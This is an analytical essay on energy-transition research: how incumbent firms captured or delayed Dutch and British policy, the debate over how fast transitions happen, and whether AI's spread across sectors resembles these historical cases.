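Like the Netherlands, Britain started from a long-term goal, but it put the goal into law. The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the government to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% between 1990 and 2050, with limits for each five-year period. An independent committee reports to Parliament every year, and the government has to reply. The committee does not choose the policies, and the comparison raises doubts about how well the system would hold up if emissions fell more slowly than the targets required. Even so, a British government can change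 the 2050 target only in specific circumstances, such as a significant development in climate science, whereas a new Dutch cabinet could drop the energy transition by leaving it out of the coalition agreement.

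## How do incumbents capture or stall a transition, and what has overcome them?

The Dutch economics ministry gave established energy companies a leading role in its transition programme, but other incumbents have had to work harder for a say. Magda Smink, an innovation researcher at Utrecht University, studied how incumbents influenced Dutch policy on biofuels, biomethane, LED lighting and deposits on plastic bottles. In *The role of incumbents in the Dutch energy transition* (2016), she lists five tactics: joining official discussions early, offering an alternative plan, presenting private interests as public ones, commissioning research, and speaking through the media when a decision is near. Incumbents can use these tactics to stop a change, slow it down or take it over.

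### Writing the rules

Britain's Capacity Market pays power station owners to be available when electricity demand is high. *Unpacking 'regime resistance' in low-carbon transitions* (Lockwood, Mitchell and Hoggett, 2019) examined how energy companies lobbied over the scheme's design. It found that the companies had both influence and structural power, which means that ministers take a company's interests into account because the country depends on it. Most of the contracts in the first auction, in 2014, went to existing plants, including coal and nuclear stations. But the paper also found that the companies' power was limited, and depended on what each company wanted, the institutions it was dealing with and the ideas it put forward.

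Incumbents can help shape rules that never come before a parliament. Lighting companies worked with the Dutch government in a task force on energy-efficient lamps. Smink notes that interested companies also write technical standards, in committees where incumbents are strongly represented. A standard for fittings, for example, can determine whether a newcomer's lamp works in existing buildings.

### Describing the problem

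Dutch shops have long charged a deposit on large plastic bottles, and the packaging industry wanted to abolish it. In a newspaper interview reproduced by Wikiwijs, a Dutch site for teaching materials, Smink says the industry had been proposing alternatives for fifteen years. It stressed the cost of deposits, never their environmental benefits, and blamed consumers for litter. Its main alternative was Plastic Heroes, a system for collecting plastic waste separately. If careless consumers cause litter, then the obvious remedy is a public campaign, which requires little change from the companies that sell the bottles.

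In the early 2010s the industry persuaded a state secretary to plan the end of the deposit, although one of its own advisers doubted its cost figures. In a lower house debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Invloed bedrijfslobby's* (2016), a Socialist member said that people had fiddled with the research, but he opposed the industry and his accusation proves little by itself.

### Joining in order to slow down

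The Dutch word *meestribbelen* means resisting a plan while appearing to go along with it. *Explorative Transition Governance* calls this "hindering through cooperation". When the Dutch government planned to make fuel suppliers blend biofuel into petrol and diesel, Shell insisted that biofuels should be as sustainable as possible instead of opposing them, which Smink considers a way of delaying the decision. The oil industry helped write the sustainability criteria and, together with carmakers, presented research showing that biofuels led to higher emissions. The industry also argued that tax exemptions for biofuels cost the treasury too much and sent Dutch tax money abroad.

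Some of these objections were sound, and many independent scientists shared the worry that fuel crops would displace food or forests. Officials therefore can't recognise *meestribbelen* by the quality of the argument. They learn more by asking the company which conditions would satisfy it and seeing whether it accepts the rule once those conditions are met.

### Absorbing the newcomer

Dutch farmers used to make biogas from manure and crop waste and burn it to generate electricity. Biogas can also be purified into biomethane, which flows through ordinary gas pipes, and from about 2006 gas traders and network operators took an interest in it. Smink, Koch and colleagues, in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the emerging renewable energy field*, studied the next six years using 250 news articles and 15 interviews. They conclude that the gas companies' ultimate aim was to keep gas central to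 the Dutch energy system while the Groningen field declined.

In February 2008 the Dutch economics minister refused to subsidise biomethane because it was "too expensive". In 2011 biomethane projects received €1 billion, two-thirds of the main renewable energy subsidy. The gas companies worked through associations that included the ministry, such as the gas platform of the Dutch transition programme, which had published its plans for biomethane in 2007. They employed professional staff and wrote an action plan, which the ministry's executive agency adopted word for word. They also proposed funding biomethane by moving subsidy from wind power to gas. The farmers' association relied on volunteers and mostly asked for help with its members' losses. It publicised its message in farming newspapers, usually after the government had made its decision.

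By the end of 2012 the government had carried out all ten of the gas companies' proposals and five of the farmers' thirteen. This count exaggerates the difference in influence. Some of the gas companies' proposals, such as exchanging knowledge, were easy to grant, and the ministry belonged to the associations that made the proposals. One of the most important changes, a new way of measuring renewable energy, followed a European directive. The new method favoured gas and heat over electricity by a factor of 2.4 and made biomethane the cheapest renewable option on paper.

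The farmers still lost a lot. The government cut the subsidy for electricity from biogas until production was no longer profitable, and the new subsidy for heat was too low for small plants to break even. The innovation survived and grew, but in large installations that suited the gas network.

### Using a crisis

During the recession of 2009, Germany paid €2,500 to anyone who scrapped a car at least nine years old and bought a new one. The government called this an environmental premium and spent €5 billion on about two million cars. The scheme's main purpose was to protect jobs, which was reasonable in a deep recession. But the new cars only had to meet a basic emissions standard, and nearly all of them ran on petrol or diesel. The crisis gave the government unusual power over the car industry, and it used the money to keep the industry as it was.

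### British electricity and the end of coal

British electricity companies combined several methods of resisting change, which Geels groups into four forms of power. Instrumental power is the money, staff and contacts that help a company win a particular decision. Discursive power is the ability to shape how people talk about an issue, as when companies promoted "clean coal". Material power is the engineering and capital to improve the old technology, such as plans to capture carbon from coal plants. Institutional power comes from rules and political habits that already favour the incumbents.

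In 2014 Geels concluded that the resilience of coal, gas and nuclear power was cancelling out the benefits of Britain's growing renewable supply. He thought policymakers and many of his colleagues expected too much of green innovation. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but gas and nuclear power remain, so his argument has failed only for coal.

Coal's decline had begun a century earlier, in the mines. Turnheim and Geels (2013), in *The destabilisation of existing regimes*, attribute the decline from 1913 to 1967 to three processes that affected one another: outside pressure, the industry's responses, and a gradual loss of commitment to the old ways of working.

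British mines produced a record 287 million tons in 1913. Between the wars, foreign customers bought less and ships switched to oil, but mine owners kept trying to sell the same product to the same kinds of customer. They cut wages, which led to the General Strike of 1926, and later shared out production under quotas that Parliament approved.

The state then became the industry's strongest defender. It nationalised the mines in 1947 and invested heavily, because the country was short of fuel. Demand began to fall in 1957 because oil was cheap, the railways were giving up steam, and the Clean Air Act of 1956 restricted smoke from household fires. The government taxed fuel oil and kept power stations burning coal, but its commitment was weakening, and in a 1967 policy paper it accepted that coal would shrink in favour of nuclear power, oil and North Sea gas. Mining jobs had by then fallen from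 about 700,000 to 400,000 in ten years.

*Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) extends the history to 1997. The 1973 oil shock revived the coal industry for a while, and in 1974 the government backed a plan for new mines. Margaret Thatcher's government reversed this policy. It built up coal stocks before the miners' strike of 1984–85 and defeated the union. After the government privatised the electricity companies in 1990, they built gas-fired power stations.

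Over these eight decades, coal lost customers whenever they had a practical alternative, but the industry collapsed only when the government stopped protecting it, so the timing of the collapse depended on politics. Coal was already losing its best markets in the 1920s, yet it still had public support fifty years later, and a jump in the oil price was enough to renew that support.

Britain's coal-fired electricity declined much faster. Isoaho and Markard (2020) studied the public debate over coal and found that it declined rapidly once the industry's resistance collapsed. The promise of clean coal had failed, wind power was growing, and policy was adding pressure. Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013 and doubled it in 2015. Coal's share of electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 9% in 2016.

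### Does setting an end date work?

The British government announced in November 2015 that it would end coal power by 2025. Coal's share of electricity had already almost halved by then, so the date cannot explain most of the fall. The deadline mattered more afterwards. Ministers had brought it forward to October 2024 by the time gas prices soared in 2022, and they kept it, though they paid a few coal plants to stand by for the winter. The last plant closed on 30 September 2024.

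Incumbents can support an end date for one product and resist one for the next, as lamp manufacturers did in the European Union (EU). The EU removed ordinary incandescent bulbs from sale in steps between 2009 and 2012, before the market had moved away from them. Philips, one of the largest manufacturers, had called for an end to these bulbs in 2006 because it sold more profitable replacements. But manufacturers wanted more time for halogen lamps, and the EU postponed most of the halogen ban from 2016 to 2018.

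Setting a phase-out date also leads companies to seek compensation. Germany's 2020 coal law promised two operators €4.35 billion for closing lignite plants and mines by 2038, though critics objected that many of the plants would soon have been unprofitable anyway. The Netherlands gave the owners of its new coal plants a decade's notice and little else. Two of them sued, and a Dutch court rejected their claims in 2022. Long notice can therefore replace some of the compensation to companies, but not help for workers, as the Limburg and British coalfields show.

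The Dutch government made a deposit on small plastic bottles the default. It would take effect in 2021 unless the packaging industry cut the number of bottles in litter by more than 70% (Van Looveren, *Deposit for small plastic bottles in the Netherlands*, 2018). The industry again offered its own plan (Plastic Soup Foundation, *Clarity about the Dutch anti-deposit plan*, 2019), but the government could now judge it against a measurable target. In April 2020, the state secretary agreed a 15-cent deposit with the industry (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, *Deposit on small plastic bottles for less litter*, 2020). A default like this makes delay work against the industry, which had benefited from delay for fifteen years.

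However, the industry kept control of how the scheme worked. Producers run it, and an industry foundation keeps the deposits that customers don't reclaim. These came to €87 million in 2022, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and the foundation has to spend them on recycling and publicity. Customers returned only 68% of bottles that year, against a legal target of 90%, and Utrecht University's *Evaluation of deposit scheme* found collection still below the target. CE Delft's *Deposit Return System take-back obligation* examines one possible remedy, which is to require shops to accept bottles. They currently have no such duty.

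### Watchdogs and rival lobbies

Independent oversight has a shorter record. Britain's climate committee advised in its first report, in December 2008, that coal plants should not run without carbon capture beyond the early 2020s. The government eventually followed that timetable, but ministers also faced European air pollution rules and protests against a new coal plant at Kingsnorth, so nobody can say how much the advice contributed. An independent body can at least keep attention on a deadline when ministers change.

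Subsidies can create a new lobby to oppose the old one, as guaranteed payments did in Germany. Geels et al. (2016) compared electricity in Germany and Britain from 1990 to 2014 and found that new entrants drove the German transition, while established British companies adapted by building large renewable plants. The Dutch government also subsidized biogas farmers, but stopped suddenly in August 2006 when it judged that its renewable electricity target was within reach. Three-quarters of the farmers' plants were later running at a loss. Support has to last long enough for newcomers to earn money before they can be useful allies.

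Ashford and Hall (2018) argue that policies built around incumbents, with targets limited to foreseeable technology, tend to let those companies evolve instead of being displaced. They add that policies backing new entrants may produce technologies only slightly better than the old ones. Because both approaches can be slow, Ashford and Hall also call for strict regulation.

### When incumbents help

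Incumbents can also speed up a transition because they have money, skilled staff and millions of customers. Smink and her co-authors, who documented the gas companies' advantages, also concluded that they accelerated institutional change. Farmers had failed for decades to win stable support for biogas, but the gas companies obtained it within about four years. Upgrading biogas to biomethane can also waste less energy, because a farm that burns biogas for electricity often has no use for the heat.

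Denmark's state-controlled energy company DONG went much further. It was a major user of coal when it decided in the late 2000s to move most of its production to renewables, and it became the world's largest builder of offshore wind farms. It sold its oil and gas business in 2017 and changed its name to Ørsted. Guaranteed payments for wind power made the change profitable, and its engineers already knew how to build at sea.

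Such cases have led many researchers to object to treating incumbents as villains. *Incumbent firms in sustainability transitions* (Kungl, 2025) reviews the research on their roles and finds that the debate has repeatedly gone in circles. The objection is fair, but a policy's speed is a poor measure of its results. The gas industry had forecast that biomethane could replace 8–12% of Dutch natural gas within twelve years. In the early 2020s it still supplied less than 1%. Gasunie, the network operator, now attributes growing interest in biomethane to a blending obligation that forces energy suppliers to act.

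The Dutch government defended its cooperation with large companies when members of parliament asked about Smink's findings. In written answers (Tweede Kamer, 2015), the economics minister said that environmental groups and small firms used the same five tactics, and that about two-thirds of innovation funding went to small and medium-sized businesses. He was right that the tactics are common. But Smink's evidence concerns access, and an association that has the ministry as a member has more of it than a volunteer who occasionally meets a civil servant.

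### Four tests for capture

Governments need the cooperation of companies that run power grids or sell fuel, so capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary consultation. It helps to ask who chairs the process, whose options get money, whether the government withdraws anything from the old system, and whether outsiders can trigger a review. The answers differ widely among three of the cases above.

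| | Dutch biomethane, 2006–2012 | Dutch deposit on small bottles | British coal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads?** | Associations of gas companies and officials | Ministers set the terms; producers run the scheme | Ministers, with independent advice |
| **Whose options get money?** | Mainly the gas companies' | The industry's scheme, from unclaimed deposits | Mainly large wind and gas plants |
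| **What does the old system lose?** | Nothing; small biogas producers lost support | The right to sell small bottles without a deposit | All coal generation |
| **Can outsiders force a review?** | Only through members of parliament | Partly; they can point to missed legal targets | Partly; a committee reports and the government must reply |

The third question, whether the old system was replaced, deserves the most weight. The Dutch switch to natural gas in the 1960s would look like capture on the first two, since Shell and Esso were partners in the monopoly that sold their gas, but it did replace the old system. In the biomethane case, the companies led, their options got the money, and natural gas kept its place, which together are strong evidence of capture.

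Phasing out a technology can also leave its incumbents in place. Britain ended coal power, but Drax, once its largest coal-fired station, kept its place in the market and now burns wood pellets with large renewable subsidies. In *How Deep Is Incumbency*, Stirling (2018) argues that policies aimed at a defined regime may miss the wider relations of power that support it, and can even strengthen them. He therefore puts more hope in protest and other collective action than in policy instruments alone.

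Officials can make the first two tests easier to pass. Smink advises them to write down their own ideas before they meet lobbyists, invite a range of people and keep expertise inside the government. For the fourth, outsiders need a right to be heard and to receive an answer. In March 2008 a majority of the Dutch parliament backed paying biogas producers 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate official advisers had recommended, but three months later the minister set it at 12.

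## How long do transitions take, and can policy change their speed?

Delay usually favours incumbents, but how much it weakens a government's influence depends on how fast the system is changing. Taking four years to pass a law matters little if the replacement takes fifty years, but if it takes five, most people may have already switched by the time the law passes. Energy researchers have argued since 2016 about how long transitions normally take and whether governments can shorten them.

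### Why Smil expects decades

In *Energy Transitions*, Smil (2020) expects the move away from fossil fuels to take many decades, as earlier changes of fuel did. *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* (Smil, 2024) gives dates for those earlier changes. Coal overtook wood worldwide only in 1900. Oil did not supply a quarter of fossil energy until the late 1950s, almost a century after commercial drilling began, and natural gas took about 130 years to reach the same share. Even the first of these transitions is unfinished, since nearly 3 billion people still cook or heat with wood, charcoal, straw or dung.

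Smil's main explanation for why energy transitions are slow is scale. Coal and oil had to replace about 1.5 billion tons of wood in the nineteenth century. In 2022 the world produced 8.2 billion tons of coal, almost 4.5 billion tons of oil and 2.8 billion tons of gas. A new energy source also needs new machines to use it and new networks to deliver it. Smil rejects the popular comparison with mobile phones, which largely replaced landlines within two or three decades, because a phone network is much smaller than the world's energy system.

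Most of these figures are global, and global totals hide fast changes in single countries. Britain cut its carbon emissions by a third between 1992 and 2018, and growth in India's emissions offset that cut in less than two years. The climate responds to the global total, but that total is weak evidence of how quickly one government can change one system. Smil acknowledges that small countries can shift faster, and that commitment to innovation and better energy management can make "a real difference" to the rate.

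### Ten fast cases

Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016) challenged the view that transitions always take decades or centuries. His companion paper on the history and politics of energy transitions, the source of the Dutch and French histories above, lists ten fast cases. He measured most of them by how many years a technology took to grow from 1% to 25% of its market.

| Technology or fuel | Country | Years from 1% to 25% | Period | People affected (millions) |
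|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-fuel cars (petrol or ethanol) | Brazil | 1 | 2004–2009 | 2 |
| Crude oil | Kuwait | 2 | 1946–1955 | 0.28 |
| Bottled-gas stoves | Indonesia | 3 | 2007–2010 | 216 |
| Combined heat and power | Denmark | 3 | 1976–1981 | 5.1 |
| Energy-efficient lighting ballasts | Sweden | 7 | 1991–2000 | 2.3 |
| Improved cookstoves | China | 8 | 1983–1998 | 592 |
| Natural gas | Netherlands | 10 | 1959–1971 | 11.5 |
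| End of coal power | Ontario, Canada | 11 (from 25% to zero) | 2003–2014 | 13 |
| Nuclear electricity | France | 11 | 1974–1982 | 72.8 |
| Air conditioning | United States | 16 | 1947–1970 | 52.8 |

The ten cases cover almost a billion people, but more than four-fifths of them lived in China and Indonesia and got a new stove. Some of the figures are rough. The number of people given for France is larger than the country's population has ever been. The three years given for Denmark fit its switch from oil to coal in power stations much better than the spread of combined heat and power, which took decades.

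Adoption under the stove programmes was still fast. Indonesia's government gave households a free burner, hose, regulator and first cylinder of gas, and reduced the subsidy on kerosene, the fuel it wanted them to give up. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million in 2007 to 43.3 million in 2009. In China, improved stoves had less than 1% of the market in 1982 and more than 80% by 1998. Sweden's government asked lighting experts to write a quality standard for a new type of ballast, the part that regulates current in a fluorescent lamp. It bought almost 30,000 of them for a pilot, and then subsidised sales. The new type's market share rose from about 10% in 1996 to almost 70% in 2000.

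Sovacool attributes two of the ten transitions, air conditioning and Kuwaiti oil, almost entirely to the market. Ontario's government set a 2007 deadline for closing its coal plants and missed it by seven years, after spending more than US$30 billion on cleaner supply and the grid.

He also admits the answer depends heavily on where the count begins. Air conditioning looks fast if counted from 1947, when a cheap window unit went on sale, but Willis Carrier had invented the modern system in 1902. Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars took one year if counted from the start of the national programme, or more than eight decades if counted from the first Brazilian engine that could run on ethanol. The slow cases have the same problem. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of American supply, but it grew from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925.

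### Comparing like with like

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had set small, simple changes beside the replacement of whole energy systems. They proposed a common measure, based on the S-shaped logistic curve that many technologies follow as they spread:

F = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

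F is the technology's share as a fraction of its final share, t is the year, t0 is the year it reaches half of its final share, and k sets the steepness of the curve. F is 10% when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln 9/k years before t0, and 90% the same number of years after t0. The diffusion time, from 10% to 90%, is therefore 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.39/k. Growth from 1% to 50% takes about as long, so researchers can compare cases observed at different stages.

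Grubler and his co-authors first objected that Sovacool had halved his times by measuring only to 25%, when historians of energy usually measure to 50%. Their own curve does not support this. Growth from 1% to 25% takes about 80% of a diffusion time, so the right correction is to add a quarter to his times. Without Brazil and Kuwait, which they left out, his cases would then have diffusion times of about 4 to 20 years, rather than the 6 to 32 they got by doubling. The comparable times for Western European economies in the twentieth century run from 47 to 69 years, so on either correction most of the gap remains.

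Their second objection is stronger. Sovacool's Brazilian figure counts only new cars sold, but the system includes every car on the road. Flex-fuel models made up 90% of sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010. When American rules required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the fleet to have them. In Norway, electric cars' share of the fleet has similarly lagged behind their share of sales.

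The third objection is that a count starting at 1% leaves out the formative phase, in which firms test a technology and find its first buyers. In a sample of 16 energy technologies, this phase lasted 22 years on average. Many of the fast cases were in countries that adopted technologies already developed elsewhere. French engineers, for example, began with an American reactor type.

Finally, the amount that has to change matters. Grubler and colleagues compared the diffusion times of four kinds of change in American and Soviet transport:

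| Kind of change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| One technology on an existing system: replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading a system: treated sleepers (US), electrified track (USSR) | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building a system: the railway network | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two waves |
| Combining systems: all transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

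The two countries had opposite economic systems but similar transition times at most levels, which suggests that the form of government mattered less than how many things had to change together. However, this comparison covers only two countries, and the Soviet Union built its railways somewhat faster.

Sovacool partly conceded the point in a reply written with Geels, the main developer of the multi-level perspective. *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions* (Sovacool and Geels, 2016) asks researchers to specify which part of a system they mean and at what scale, because speed varies with both. Grubler and colleagues accept that some cities, sectors or technologies can change fast. Both sides can therefore agree that Indonesia replaced its stoves in a few years and that the world will not replace its energy system that quickly. They disagree about how much the Indonesian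 case should encourage anyone hoping for a fast global transition.

### Are governed transitions faster?

Kern and Rogge (2016) argue in *The pace of governed energy transitions* that past transitions may be a poor guide to the pace of future ones because few people were trying to bring them about. Many governments, firms and campaigners are now working deliberately towards low-carbon energy, innovation in one country helps others, and the 2015 Paris climate agreement showed political will. Kern had evaluated the Dutch transition programme, so he knew how badly a governed transition could go.

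Grubler and his co-authors answered that "political will" is a poor substitute for understanding what drives the speed of change. Suzuki, Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *Have climate policies accelerated energy transitions?*, then tested whether climate policy speeds up transitions in electricity, using data from the G7 countries and the European Union. If it does, low-carbon sources should have grown faster as policies multiplied after 1990. For each five-year period from 1960 to 2020, they calculated how much each source's output changed per year, as a percentage of total electricity generation.

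Low-carbon electricity grew fastest in 1980–85, by 2.3% of total generation a year, as countries built nuclear plants after the oil crises. After 2005 it grew at less than half that rate, although governments introduced more climate policies in 2005–2010 than in any other period. Fossil generation fell after 2005, but mainly because demand for electricity had stopped growing, so even modest growth in wind and solar power could replace some fossil generation.

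This is good evidence against the claim that climate policy had already made transitions unusually fast. It is much weaker evidence that governments cannot accelerate a transition, because governments drove the record period. In the study's fastest episode, France in 1979–84, low-carbon output grew by 10% of total generation a year and fossil output fell by 4.4%. The Messmer plan was as deliberate as any climate policy, and France was replacing imported oil during an emergency. Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge that a count of policies does not measure how strict they are, and that they cannot observe how electricity would have developed without climate policies.

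Individual countries have moved faster than the group. Britain cut fossil generation each year by 5.1% of total electricity output in 2011–16, when its carbon price was helping to push out coal. Of the thirteen fastest episodes in the study, only Ukraine's in the early 1990s was steeper, and Ukraine's electricity demand was collapsing at the time. But no country has kept up such a pace for long. A pathway that limits warming to 1.5°C would require the G7 and the EU to raise low-carbon output by 5.1% a year and cut fossil output by 2.7% a year from 2020 to 2035. France and Spain each exceeded both rates in the 1980s, but only for five years.

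The study's data end in 2022, and researchers' views have shifted since. Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025), including Kern and Rogge, start from the premise in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* that several such transitions are now accelerating. Forecasters have also been too cautious. Lang (2025), in *Ten years on from the Paris Agreement*, recalls that in 2015 both BP and the International Energy Agency assumed only modest growth in renewables. Kern and Rogge may turn out to have been right that transitions would accelerate, though later than they expected.

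### A law that takes four years

The logistic curve can be used to estimate how far a technology will have spread by the time a law takes effect. Suppose lawmakers start work when a technology has 10% of its final share, and their law takes effect four years later. With a diffusion time of eight years, k is 4.39/8, or about 0.55. The midpoint of the curve comes four years after the 10% mark, so the law takes effect when the technology has half of its final share. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, and for lawmakers who start at 1%.

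| Diffusion time | Share when the law takes effect, if work began at 10% | Share when the law takes effect, if work began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 15% | 1.5% |
| 8 years | 50% | 8% |
| 4 years | 90% | 45% |

When a transition takes 40 years, as it does for a large infrastructure, adoption changes little during four years of drafting and debate, but a four-year transition will be over before lawmakers who start at 10% adoption have finished. If AI spreads in years rather than decades, lawmakers will face the conditions in the bottom two rows of the table.

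Four years is not unusually slow for a law. Newell's *Towards an orderly and just global energy transition* cites two treaties as exceptions to the usual slow pace of international agreements: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, concluded in under three years, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which took two. If diffusion takes eight years and work on the law starts at 10% adoption, cutting the four years to two would let the law take effect at 25% adoption instead of 50%.

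Starting earlier helps more, but it brings back the Collingridge dilemma, and many technologies that reach 1% go no further. No one can be sure at the time whether a technology has reached 10% of its final share, because the final share is not yet known. Adoption can also fall, as it did for Brazil's first ethanol cars.

The example treats the curve as fixed, but laws are often meant to change it. Indonesia's free stoves sped up adoption, and a phase-out date reduces use of the old technology. People also react before a law takes effect, as Norwegians did when they rushed to buy electric cars ahead of the VAT change. And a law may matter a great deal even when adoption has reached 90%. Cars were already everywhere in America in 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power over their safety design, but the rules could still apply to every new model. Lawmakers who act late mostly lose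 the chance to choose a different system.

### What makes a transition faster

People can replace an appliance quickly when nothing around it has to change. A household that buys a new gas stove can keep its kitchen and pots. Gas spread quickly in the Netherlands partly because most homes already had gas pipes. An electric car, however, needs charging points that a petrol car does not.

Cost and benefit to the individual buyer explain much of the rest. Grubler and colleagues cite two classic studies of industrial innovations, in which diffusion times ranged from 2 years, for the tin can in American brewing, to 52 years, for an electric humidity gauge in British weaving. The investment a firm had to make and the profit it expected accounted for most of the difference within each industry. In one of the studies, doubling the investment slowed adoption unless profitability rose by a factor of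 2.3. Programmes that remove the initial cost, as Indonesia's did, therefore address one of the strongest obstacles to adoption. But India ran numerous programmes to change how households cook without achieving a comparable shift, and it appears less often in lists of cases because researchers mostly write up successes.

Countries that adopt late can copy the pioneers and skip much of the formative phase. Car ownership in the United States grew throughout the twentieth century, while in Japan most of the growth took place in a few decades after 1950. Late adopters also tend to level off at lower rates of use. By the 1990s, Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had had in the 1930s. A government that waits can therefore avoid the pioneers' slow start, but it will inherit a design that others chose.

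Emergencies can shorten even the formative phase. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining petrol, all emerged unusually fast around the Second World War. Military buyers hardly cared about the price, demand was certain, and companies shared their patents and know-how. Peacetime governments can copy some of this, for example by guaranteeing purchases, but they will rarely find buyers who care so little about cost and risk.

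It also helps if no strong industry resists the transition. *The Politics of Accelerating Low-Carbon Transitions* (Roberts, Geels and colleagues, 2018) notes that Denmark had no strong oil industry to defend oil heating, and that Britain's railways were in deep trouble when roads overtook them. Where incumbents are strong, a policy can gradually create its own supporters, as it did in Germany. It can also create opponents. Some solar subsidies attracted so many investors that costs rose sharply and governments cut the subsidies back.

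The sociologist Everett Rogers, as summarised by Grubler et al., found that a decision by an authority does not necessarily speed up adoption if people think an innovation is worse than what it would replace.

### What speed costs

Public debate takes time, and a government in a hurry is tempted to skip it. Newell, Geels and Sovacool (2022), in *Navigating tensions between rapid and just low-carbon transitions*, identify two trade-offs. Wide participation can make a transition fairer but slows it down. France's reactor programme, which began without a parliamentary vote, illustrates this trade-off. Mobilising incumbents can speed up a transition but may entrench existing injustices, as Dutch biomethane illustrates.

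Some fast transitions were disasters for the people who lived through them. Sovacool notes that Japan lost about 70% of its oil imports after the American embargo of 1941, and that Cuba and North Korea lost most of their energy or oil imports when Soviet supplies ended around 1990. Japan's leaders responded with military force. In Cuba and North Korea, planners protected the elite at the expense of ordinary people. He also warns that China's stove programme ran under a communist government and Brazil's original ethanol programme under a military one, in conditions democracies would not accept.

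But skipping the debate does not always save time. Newell argues that governments that speed up a transition without attending to fairness are unlikely to get far. Business opponents and their media allies can organise a backlash against measures imposed from above, and poorer countries resist demands to do more when rich countries pay too little. The Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which small groups of donor countries offer money to coal-dependent ones, are meant to move faster than global negotiations, but civil society groups complain that the negotiators consulted hardly anyone outside business. Indonesia's partnership requires it to buy carbon capture technology from Japan, one of the donors, and lets coal plants built for strategic industrial projects run until 2050 if they cut their emissions by 35% within ten years.

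## Is AI a transition of the same kind, and how fast is it moving?

A sewer network or a heating system meets one social need, but AI meets many. Doctors, programmers, banks and schools use it inside systems that existed before it. The spread of AI is therefore not a single sociotechnical transition, though it may set off several at different times.

The multi-level perspective still works within a sector. Software development has a regime of job descriptions, review procedures and shared ideas about good code, and AI coding tools have already moved from a niche into the mainstream market. Medicine's regime of licensing, liability rules and hospital routines has changed much less. The rapid improvement of AI models is part of the landscape for a hospital, because nobody who works there can alter it, but it is the daily business of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers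 (companies that train the most capable AI models). As with the "electricity regime", analysts have to specify which system they mean before claiming that AI has changed it.

The framework fits AI worst in its account of niches. Usually outsiders develop the new technology while incumbents improve the old one, but Google and Microsoft already dominated much of the digital economy when they funded a large part of the work on today's AI models.

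### Earlier attempts at the comparison

Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats AI as a regime in its own right. He uses "regime" more broadly than Geels does, to mean the whole arrangement of money, machines, firms and rules. Finance pays for infrastructure such as chips and data centres, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not raise productivity. Investors put in more money because they expect productivity to rise, so the cycle can run for years before anyone knows whether they were right.

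Herrera's main worry is that these parts will become misaligned. Investors may build more than users will pay for, and capability may grow faster than organisations can adapt. The few firms that own the infrastructure may decide who gets access to it, while regulators respond too late. Herrera says these propositions are conceptual, and he tests none of them. The framework is also so broad that almost any problem with AI would count as a misalignment. But it separates things that people often lump together as "AI progress", and each of them can be measured on its own.

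The Dutch government's scientific council compared AI with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, which it calls system technologies. These are useful in many sectors, keep improving, and prompt other inventions. The council thinks AI is most like electricity, because researchers worked on both long before anyone knew what would make money. It expects societies to take decades to absorb AI. It argues that technologies now cross borders faster, but that people do not necessarily learn to trust them or fit them into their work any faster. The council made this comparison before chatbots became popular, so we can test its expectation against current data.

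Most transition research looks at one system at a time, which makes it less useful for understanding AI. Some scholars have begun to study transitions across several systems, and find that a slow system can hold back a fast one. Norway's switch to electric cars was easier because its electricity was already almost entirely renewable. More recently, planned data centres, hydrogen plants and other large users have overwhelmed Norwegian grid companies, so projects have to queue for a connection. AI depends on power grids in the same way, however quickly the software improves.

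The "deep transitions" approach works on a still larger scale. Davies and Schot (2026), in *Deep Transitions*, describe industrialisation as a single long shift in which many systems adopted the same basic rules, such as mass production and reliance on fossil fuels. They hope for a second shift towards sustainability and equality. For AI, the approach raises the question of whether separate sectors will adopt a common rule, for example that a machine should do any task it can do more cheaply than a person. Each sector might adopt such a rule for its own reasons, without any ministry having decided on it.

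### Five differences from the historical cases

Governments in the energy cases had clear goals, such as less oil in Denmark and new cars without emissions in Norway. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. A single government may want faster adoption, better jobs, national independence and fewer dangerous models, and some of these goals conflict. Nobody chose the car as a goal either, so in this respect AI is more like the American road system than Norwegian electric cars. The lessons of the successful programmes are harder to apply when officials cannot say what success would be.

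AI also affects many sectors at once. Electricity did too, but over several decades. The energy programmes each had one or two responsible ministries, whereas AI concerns the ministries of health, education, justice, labour and defence in the same year. The sectors will probably change at different speeds. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 outlook by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, forecast that the physical parts of scientific research would advance proportionally less than the digital parts. A government may therefore face a fast transition in software and a slow one in construction.

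Private capital is leading the building of AI, as it led the spread of trams and cars. In this respect AI differs mainly from the programmes in which governments succeeded, where the state controlled prices or networks. The scale of spending is new. The main Dutch subsidy scheme for transition experiments had a budget of €35 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Few governments could redirect spending on that scale with subsidies.

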